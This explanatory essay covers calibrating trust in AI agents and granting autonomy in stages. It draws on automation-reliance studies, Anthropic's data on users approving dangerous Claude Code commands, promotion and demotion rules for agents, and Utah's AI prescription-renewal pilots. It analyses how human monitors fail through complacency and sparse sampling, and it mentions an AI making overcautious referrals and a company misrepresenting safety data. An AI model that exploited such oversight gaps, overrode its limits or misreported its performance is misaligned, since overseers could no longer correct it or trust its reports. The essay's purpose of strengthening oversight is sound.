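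The formula for rating suppliers gives a rough standard for how much one mistake should matter. If the agent has handled 10 invoices correctly, a mistake on the next one lowers its estimated reliability from 0.92 to 0.85. After 100 correct invoices, a mistake lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.98. The formula treats all mistakes alike, but some reveal more than others. If the agent pays an obvious forgery, the manager may reasonably conclude that it doesn't check for forgeries at all.

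### Seeing the machine get it wrong

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies with students at Cameron University. The students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

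Abbass and colleagues describe a change from misuse to disuse, in which people relied on the aid too much when they were new to it and too little once they had experience. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with the participant's eliminated the disuse, even when participants could not see the aid's individual decisions.

An example suggests why the comparison helped. Suppose a student would misjudge 40 of 200 slides and the aid would misjudge 20. If she notices most of the aid's errors but few of her own, the aid will seem less accurate than she is. A running score corrects this by counting both sets of errors in the same way. The manager could similarly have a clerk independently process a sample of the agent's invoices, then check both sets of results.

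Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a similar pattern in forecasting and named it in the title of their 2015 paper, *Algorithm Aversion*. In some of their experiments, participants chose either a statistical model or a person to predict how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

The two sets of findings seem to conflict, because seeing the machine's better performance corrected disuse in only one of them. The form of the evidence may explain why. People who watch individual forecasts see every miss and have to work out the comparison themselves, whereas participants in the soldier experiments received a summary of it. If that is right, a manager who reads the agent's mistakes one by one may judge it less accurately than one who reads a monthly comparison with the clerk.

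### When people stop checking

Complacency is the failure to check a machine as closely as its errors warrant. It tends to follow a run of good performance, when checking starts to feel like a waste of time. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found it mainly where people had several tasks competing for their attention. A clerk who approves an agent's payments between phone calls works under these conditions. The review also found that complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone did not fix it.

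Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asked users by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

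That figure alone does not show that users were careless, since nearly all the commands may have been safe. Users did reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, but people have more reasons to reject a plan than a routine command. To find out whether users were checking the commands, someone had to include one they should have refused.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

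An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The experiment has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Those who had answered 50 requests may also have been quick and careless from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop from 17 to 5 per cent. Anthropic also published the results to support a change in its product, which now uses the automated check by default on most plans. But the testers stopped only about one obvious danger in seven, so human approval would still be a poor check if real users did twice as well.

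If the clerk who reviews the agent's payments behaved like these programmers, she would approve 97 per cent of genuine invoices and 86.4 per cent of forged ones. If one invoice in a hundred were forged, the manager would learn almost nothing about an invoice from her approval, because 0.89 per cent of the invoices she approved would be forgeries, compared with 1 per cent before her review. With the lower detection rate late in a session, the figure would be 0.98 per cent.

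The automated check also did better in real sessions, though this evidence is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. However, users generally chose the method themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

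### Justified trust or habit?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how new and experienced users supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

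Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This change would produce some extra interruptions by itself. It could account for all of them if users interrupted 21 per cent of turns when the agent ran freely and 1 per cent when they approved each step, assuming that both kinds of session have about the same number of turns. Users would then interrupt 5 per cent of turns overall when a fifth of sessions run freely and 9 per cent when two fifths do. Such a large gap between the two rates seems unlikely, so some of the increase probably comes from users watching more closely or knowing better when to step in.

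People who interrupt an agent are paying it some attention, but they interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of interruptions that Claude sorted, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent came from users who thought the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent from users who already had enough help to carry on alone. A user can interrupt often for these reasons and still overlook a dangerous command.

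The rise in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. Users who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting ones in the data. The average could then rise without any individual trusting the agent more. Anthropic adds that some users may simply have been adjusting the default setting to suit their preferences.

Users whose trust was well calibrated would give an agent more freedom on tasks it does well and watch it more closely on tasks it does badly. Anthropic's data on other companies' software built on Claude seem to show less supervision where mistakes are more likely. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes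 impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may set a disproportionate share of the complex tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but neither implies that the agents are more reliable on complex tasks.

The usage data therefore cannot show whether users' trust is justified or just habit. The experiment with dangerous commands is better suited to this, and it suggests that users approve single commands out of habit. A user who stops approving each command may still be making a sensible choice, because a check that catches one danger in twenty offers little protection. But the agent may still need a check, so this is a reason to replace the current one with a better one.

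### Does teaching users help?

Muir advised teaching people how automation works, but the evidence that this remedies both failures depends on what people learn. In the soldier experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why the aid might err increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. For example, if the invoice agent's developer told the manager that it struggles with blurred scans, she might start excusing all of its mistakes, including those on sharp invoices.

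Telling people a system's reliability has worked better. In a simulated combat-identification task, 24 participants used an aid whose reliability varied, and the experimenters told half of them how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their reliance on the aid more appropriately than the others. Across the experiment, participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability did not correlate with how much they relied on it, so a questionnaire about those beliefs would have been a poor way to judge whether the information had helped.

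In *Learning Affects Trust*, Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues (2022) tried a much broader kind of teaching in two-day online workshops, where children and parents programmed voice agents for Amazon's Alexa and discussed how technology might affect society. Forty-nine people completed at least one of the three surveys. In about a quarter of the written answers, participants indicated that the programming had changed their trust, most often for reasons related to where the agent gets its information. When participants explained such changes, they mentioned predictability, competence and integrity, but never benevolence.

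The workshops shifted people's opinions in different directions. After the programming, participants from Western, industrialised countries rated Alexa as less competent, while those who had never studied AI rated it as more dependable. Van Brummelen and colleagues made many comparisons in a small group, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They also did not compare the ratings with how often Alexa was right, so the results show that teaching can change trust but not that it improves calibration. The same problem affects earlier studies they cite, in which children trusted robots less after lessons about them, because less trust is an improvement only if the children had trusted the robots too much.

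More recently, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, make calibration an explicit goal and want pupils to learn how a model works before they train one. In one example, pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw their sorting rules as a tree, and then write the rules as a program. They also modify the activity and eventually design their own version. Haritz and colleagues argue that pupils who can explain a model's mistakes will know better when to rely on it. Their argument is reasonable, but it is based on other research, not on measured effects of such lessons. The soldier experiments also show that people can understand why a machine errs and still trust it too much.

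They also cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning. Almost 60 per cent of the entries on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, involved only pressing a button or using a finished model. Pupils who did only these activities would have learned little about why models fail.

General lessons would not give the manager the facts she most needs. She could understand machine learning well and still not know how often the agent misreads foreign invoices. The evidence favours teaching her the agent's error rate on each kind of invoice and how it compares with the clerk's, then observing whether she checks the right invoices.

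### Growing trust and growing capabilities

Suppose the developer freezes the invoice agent and the manager uses it for a year. Her trust may grow a great deal, perhaps for good reasons, such as 299 clean payments. She may also have learned which invoices to give it and how to word her instructions. Or she may just have stopped checking its work. Whatever the reason, the agent's capabilities have not changed.

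Something similar may have happened with Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models were released, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them. But a smooth increase would also be expected if users had gradually got used to not checking. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling, which suggests that turn length also depends on who is using the agent.

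Anthropic has stronger evidence about its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The higher success rate is evidence that the agent improved, or at least that the staff got better at using it, but the fall in interventions is not, because it could also have happened if the staff had become complacent. Likewise, a firm that raised its agent's payment limit because the manager no longer felt the need to check its work would be relying on a change in the manager's attitude rather than on evidence that the agent had improved.

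## When should a machine be allowed to do more on its own?

Under staged autonomy, an agent's permissions grow or shrink in steps tied to evidence. The invoice agent might start by drafting payments for a clerk, then pay small invoices alone, and later larger ones. The firm has to decide what evidence justifies each step, who may approve it and what will reverse it. Hospitals already make such decisions about trainee doctors, and several recent schemes for AI borrow their approach.

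### How doctors earn authority

Medical educators divide a doctor's work into entrustable professional activities (EPAs). *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, a guide for these educators, defines an EPA as a unit of professional practice that a supervisor can entrust to a sufficiently competent learner. Most EPAs require several competencies at once, so the guide recommends assessing the whole activity instead of each competency separately. The results from the simulated sheepdogs support this recommendation, since the dogs did worse at collecting and driving together than at either one alone.

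An assessment ends in a decision about how much supervision the trainee still needs. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* gives the most common scale:

1. The trainee watches but does not perform the activity.
2. The trainee performs it under direct, proactive supervision.
3. The trainee performs it, and a supervisor is quickly available on request.
4. The supervisor stays at a distance or reviews the work afterwards.
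5. The trainee supervises more junior colleagues.

Some scales have finer steps. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a scheme for Taiwanese radiation technologists in which, at level 3, a supervisor first checks every item, then only the key items, and finally the key items only if needed. A clerk could supervise the invoice agent in the same way, checking every invoice at first, then only those with new bank details, and eventually only those the agent referred to her.

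*Approaching Training-Practice Gaps After the Transition* explains that trainees qualify for each activity separately, whenever they are ready for it. The right level of supervision also depends on the patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a student who takes the history of a 29-year-old with a cough. A supervisor who is happy to hear about it afterwards might want to be in the room if the patient were 49 and also had chest pain.

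Medicine is less helpful for deciding where to set the pass mark. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* found no gold standard for deciding when to entrust a task to a trainee, and the checklist it tested does not set a clear threshold between levels of supervision.

### Rating AI tools like trainees

Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, proposed judging AI tools in a similar way. They were writing about tools for medical education, such as software that screens medical school applications, not tools that treat patients. They would assess each tool for ability, integrity and benevolence, the three qualities Mayer and colleagues named. They define integrity as transparency and honesty, and benevolence as alignment with ethical principles. They would use an entrustment scale designed for AI to decide how large a role each tool should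 have.

In *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into six levels, ordered by how much harm an unreviewed mistake could do. Level 1 covers clerical work such as formatting and summarising. At level 5, the AI helps staff to identify students who may need support, and the school must keep audit trails and let students appeal. Level 0 is for jobs that no AI should currently do without review, such as grading or admissions. The levels apply to jobs rather than tools, so an excellent record of summarising notes does not qualify a tool to grade students.

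Patil and colleagues also explain where the comparison with trainees fails. They say that a trainee learns from correction and is accountable for the results, while an AI system does not learn this way, is not accountable, and may get worse without warning when its developer updates it. The claim about learning is too broad, because developers can build agents that store and reuse corrections, but the points about accountability and updates hold. *SCALES-AI*, a similar scale for emergency-medicine education, therefore calls for a new rating whenever the model, its prompt, its source material or the relevant guidelines change.

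### A rule for promotion

None of these scales gives a formula for moving an agent from one level to the next. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose one that applies to each of an agent's skills separately. Both work for Pheo Inc, and the formula is part of a control system they designed. It has four states.

| State | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
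| Pre-L0, observe only | Watches people work and produces nothing | Guides what it learns |
| L0, sandbox | Writes drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Prepares outputs for use | Approves each one before it has any outside effect |
| L2, autonomous | Does the work under continuous monitoring | Steps in when exceptions arise |

An agent moves from observing to L0 once a person authorises it after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on how often people correct its work. Weber and Taneja divide the outputs into successive windows W of equal size and calculate the correction rate for each:

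ρ(W) = corrected outputs in W / all outputs in W.

The agent moves up one state after window t if it meets these conditions:

1. Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, so ρ(W_t) < ρ(W_{t−3}).
2. The rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
3. If a validated program for scoring quality exists, a set share of the outputs reaches the required score.
4. A person records an authorisation.

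The agent cannot promote itself, but it is demoted automatically if the correction rate rises above a second limit or if unfamiliar inputs make the system too uncertain. To be promoted again, it must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

Weber and Taneja give a value only for the gap of three windows, so the other numbers in this example are invented. A window holds 50 invoices, and the ceiling is 2 per cent. At L1 and L2, a rate above 6 per cent sends the agent back one state. The agent's quality scores are always good enough.

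| Window | State | Corrections | Rate | Three windows earlier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0 | 8 | 16% | – | Too early to compare |
| 2 | L0 | 6 | 12% | – | Too early to compare |
| 3 | L0 | 3 | 6% | – | Too early to compare |
| 4 | L0 | 2 | 4% | 16% | Stays, because the rate is above the ceiling |
| 5 | L0 | 1 | 2% | 12% | The manager authorises L1 |
| 6 | L1 | 0 | 0% | 6% | Eligible, but the manager decides to wait |
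| 7 | L1 | 1 | 2% | 4% | The manager authorises L2 |
| 8 | L2 | 4 | 8% | 2% | Returns to L1 automatically |
| 9 | L1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | Stays, because the rate has not fallen |

The last row shows a flaw in the rule. A correction rate of zero cannot fall, so an agent that made no mistakes from the start would never leave L0. Requiring a rate "no higher" than before, instead of "lower", would fix this.

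The rule can also promote an agent that has not improved. An agent whose error rate stays at one invoice in twenty has a 22 per cent chance of meeting the first two conditions by luck at any one check, and a better than even chance of meeting them at least once in the first three checks. Larger windows would make this less likely, but promotions would take longer.

### What a low correction rate can hide

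Even 50 invoices without a correction are weak evidence of reliability. By the formula for clean records, the true error rate could still be up to about 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The manager can accept that error rate for her small invoices but not for her large ones.

These calculations also assume that the clerk notices every mistake. If she has become complacent, the correction rate will fall even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Suppose the agent gets one invoice in ten wrong and the clerk catches 13.6 per cent of the mistakes, the same as the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The correction rate would then be about 1.4 per cent, well below the ceiling.

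Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness. They recommend that firms monitor how carefully reviewers work and plant known errors from time to time. The manager could also use the planted errors to adjust the correction rate. If the clerk catches 80 per cent of them and corrects 2 per cent of the real invoices, the agent's true error rate is about 2.5 per cent, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

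Automatic demotion has a similar problem, because people read less of the agent's work after it reaches L2. Suppose its error rate suddenly rises to 10 per cent. If somebody caught every mistake, a window of 50 invoices would trigger a demotion about three times in four. A clerk who read only five of the 50 would see no mistakes more than half the time. The firm therefore has to keep checking a reasonable share of the work after promotion, which reduces the time that promotion saves.

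Weber and Taneja distinguish three reasons why corrections may rise: the person's way of working has changed, the agent has deteriorated, or the standard for judging it has shifted. If the manager starts requiring a purchase order for every repair, the clerk will correct many invoices that would have been fine the week before. Sending the agent back to L1 is still a sensible precaution, but the agent has no fault to fix and only needs to learn the new policy.

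Weber and Taneja have not tested the promotion rule, so their pilot provides no evidence that it promotes the right agents. In the pilot, a Qwen model gave professional advice on 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and a second AI model, Gemma, scored the answers on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 when the model could only look up source material, and 0.957 after they had turned an expert's approach into explicit guidance. On an unfamiliar topic, the average fell to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770, which suggests that a good average can hide a low score on one quality. Changing the method for producing answers raised these scores to 0.957 and 0.905. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals, and Gemma scored the answers before any person had checked them.

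A scheme for clinical AI from April 2026 is more cautious. Zabolotnii and colleagues, who also have ties to a company, healthPrecision, propose three levels:

- The AI watches for discrepancies and raises alerts.
- It recommends actions, and people review its output.
- It acts directly in a few clearly defined uses, under continued supervision.

The scheme has no level at which the AI works without supervision. It also lists things to measure, including how often reviewers change the AI's output, how long each review takes and how often the AI stays within its permitted actions. Review time could help expose complacency, since a clerk who approves each invoice in two seconds is probably not reading it. The scheme leaves the thresholds to later research, so a hospital using it would have to choose its own.

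### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has been running a pilot of staged autonomy since January 2026. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. State and federal law do not normally allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months.

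Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes how the AI checks a patient's prescription history and asks clinical questions after the patient confirms that they are in Utah. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The system covers about 190 common medicines and excludes injections and drugs for pain or ADHD.

The pilot has three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. In the second, the company checks 10 per cent of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Published accounts differ on when the full review ends. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*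 (2026) puts the threshold at the first 250 patients. The difference matters because 250 patients might include very few who take any one class of medicine. Counting by class is closer to the medical model, in which trainees qualify for one activity at a time.

Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. The company reviewed those cases itself, and treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription. In the first five months of the pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31 per cent of these referrals were overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the figures would be as follows.

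| What the AI decided | Requests | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Refer the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 |

The first reviewer agreed with about 85 per cent of all the AI's decisions. An unnecessary referral takes up some of a doctor's time, but an unwise renewal could harm a patient. In the 65 cases where the AI would have renewed the prescription, the reviewers asked for more information before approving it.

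A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had objected, and usually sided with the AI. In 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate. Doctors disagree with each other, so 91 per cent probably understates how good the recommendations were. But 97 per cent is probably too high, because the published results describe a second review only where the first doctor had objected, so it could only raise the agreement rate. To account for mistaken approvals as well as mistaken objections, second doctors would also have to review a sample of the renewals that the first doctors had approved.

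Another Utah pilot has explicit pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company Legion's AI for prescription renewals must reach more than 98 per cent agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews before the prescription goes out. It must then reach more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards, before moving to monthly random checks. Doctronic's figures of 91 and 97 per cent would both miss the first mark, although the two companies may not measure agreement in the same way.

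The second stage has a larger sample and a higher pass mark, so it supports a stronger claim. An agent can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, in which case the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With nine disagreements in the next 1,000, that upper limit falls to about 1.6 per cent. But agreement with doctors does not guarantee that a renewal was right, because the doctor and the AI may overlook the same problem. The pilots therefore also need data on what happens to patients.

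Later phases rely on samples, which can easily miss rare harm. Suppose an AI renews 10,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of the renewals are dangerous. If doctors check a random 10 per cent, they have a 35 per cent chance of seeing none of the ten. Random samples are good for estimating the rate of common errors, but a hospital worried about a rare, serious error should also check every case where that error could occur, such as renewals of a drug that interacts badly with many others.

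Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines, because it had often been too cautious. This seems reasonable, since unnecessary referrals defeat the purpose of the pilot. But a system tuned to approve more doubtful cases will probably also approve more that it should have referred, so doctors would need to restart their reviews, at least for the kinds of cases the change affects.

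### Should the pilot have gone ahead?

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to attack the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

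These results are reassuring about the first phase but provide little evidence about later ones. A doctor authorised every request in that phase, so the absence of serious incidents is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. The 65 disputed renewals are more informative about the AI itself than the lack of incidents, because they show what it would have done if nobody had been checking.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that a doctor still reviewed every refill. That is a good argument for continuing the first phase, but objections to the later phases remain, because most refills would then go out without a doctor's review.

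The state has since set up a working group with the board and dropped two drugs from the list. It also changed its approach to a later pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI chooses and prescribes acne creams and gels on its own. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the board before the state approved the pilot, and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and those for the next 400 in weekly batches after they go out. From then on, a doctor checks at least 10 per cent once a month.

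Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's, because it assesses the patient and chooses a treatment instead of continuing one that a doctor chose. But it needs fewer early reviews than Legion's, presumably because acne creams can do less harm than many of the drugs that patients take for chronic conditions. This fits Patil and colleagues' advice to set supervision by the consequences of a mistake, as well as the trust game, in which a smaller possible loss calls for less reliability.

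### Taking authority away

California grants permission for driverless cars in similar stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The department cited the danger to the public and said Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. A regulator that depends on a company's reports has good reason to suspend its permits for misleading ones, because a misleading report weakens the evidence for every permission the company already has.

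Developers also restrict their own agents. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, then restored limited access with monitoring, which resembles a demotion followed by a cautious promotion. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, withholding a promotion it had already planned. In both cases, OpenAI judged the evidence about a model it stood to gain from. These decisions show that a developer will sometimes give up a commercial advantage for safety, but outsiders have no comparable view of cases in which a developer saw a warning and carried on.

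Removing an agent's authority at a bad moment can cause harm. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that an agent's actions may already be under way when it hands over control, and that the person may lack the time, knowledge or context to take over. If the invoice agent loses its permissions halfway through a payment run, a clerk has to know which suppliers it has already paid or she may pay them twice. The firm should decide in advance whether the agent finishes the current payment, and have it leave a list of what remains.

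A fraudster might try to trigger a demotion by sending the agent hundreds of strange invoices until it hands everything to an overworked clerk. Automatic demotion is still a good default, because wrongly demoting an agent usually wastes some time, while wrongly trusting one can lose large sums. But its safety depends on whether people can handle the work that comes back to them.

### Who should authorise promotion, and who pays for mistakes?

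Weber and Taneja require a person to give a recorded authorisation for every promotion, but they do not require that person to be independent. The invoice agent's seller may earn more if the agent handles more payments, and the clerk may be tired of checking them. The manager is better placed to authorise the promotion because she loses money if the agent fails, although she also saves on wages if it succeeds. She can reduce this conflict by having somebody who gains nothing from the promotion check a sample of the evidence. In Utah, Doctronic's own doctors produced the results for the first five months, and the state has begun an independent review.

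Responsibility for mistakes is harder to assign once nobody approves each decision. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Insurance can compensate a patient, and an insurer that expects to pay has its own reason to examine the evidence closely. Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name even though no clinician writes them. The name gives patients somebody to contact, but the clinician cannot fairly answer for a decision they had no chance to review. They can answer for the supervision, including whether the checks took place and whether anybody acted on the findings.

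The law firm Holland & Knight observes in *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) that American states will let AI support or even deliver care but expect licensed humans to remain accountable for it. This seems fair only if those people can also reduce the AI's authority. In the firm using the agent, whoever would have to explain a forged payment to the owners should be able to lower the agent's limit without asking the sales team or the software supplier.

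The main objection to staged autonomy is that commercial pressure may expand an agent's permissions before the evidence supports doing so. Gin and colleagues warn that without safeguards, AI products built for commercial reasons, rather than the field's own principles, will shape medical education. Similar pressure already affects human trainees: *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* notes that supervisors often make everyday decisions about trust implicitly, guided by what the clinical service needs. A backlog of invoices can make an agent seem ready for more autonomy, just as a busy ward can make a student seem ready.

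Utah provides evidence on both sides. Doctronic had good reason to want faster progress, since it charged 4 dollars for each renewal, hoped to add more medicines and was talking to regulators in other states, yet Fierce Healthcare reported that its pilot was still in the first phase after seven months. But on 5 October 2026 the state announced three more clinical pilots (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). One is Nolla's, another lets August AI refill prescriptions, and the third lets Expect Fitness plan exercises for pelvic floor disorders. Each has its own stages of review, so the state did not simply transfer Doctronic's record to them. Still, the number of AI services making clinical decisions grew before the first pilot had produced much evidence of benefit.

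Moving slowly can also harm patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. These are the company's figures, and AI renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. If the system is safe, though, every extra month of full review takes up time that doctors could put to better use for patients. The remedy for commercial pressure is therefore to decide what evidence each promotion requires before the results arrive, rather than to delay every promotion. Legion's agreement does this with its pass marks. August AI and Expect Fitness also need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight, HealthDay reports, so they cannot reduce it just because enough patients have used the service.

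An agent should have to reach the pass mark to be promoted, but reaching it should not oblige anyone to promote it. Utah's regulators might reasonably keep full review for a risky drug even if the AI passed every test. Mirsky and colleagues similarly argue that an agent seeking more autonomy should still respect the limits its user has chosen. After 3,000 clean payments, the manager could still insist on seeing every invoice above 6,200 pounds, and a trustworthy agent would keep sending them to her.
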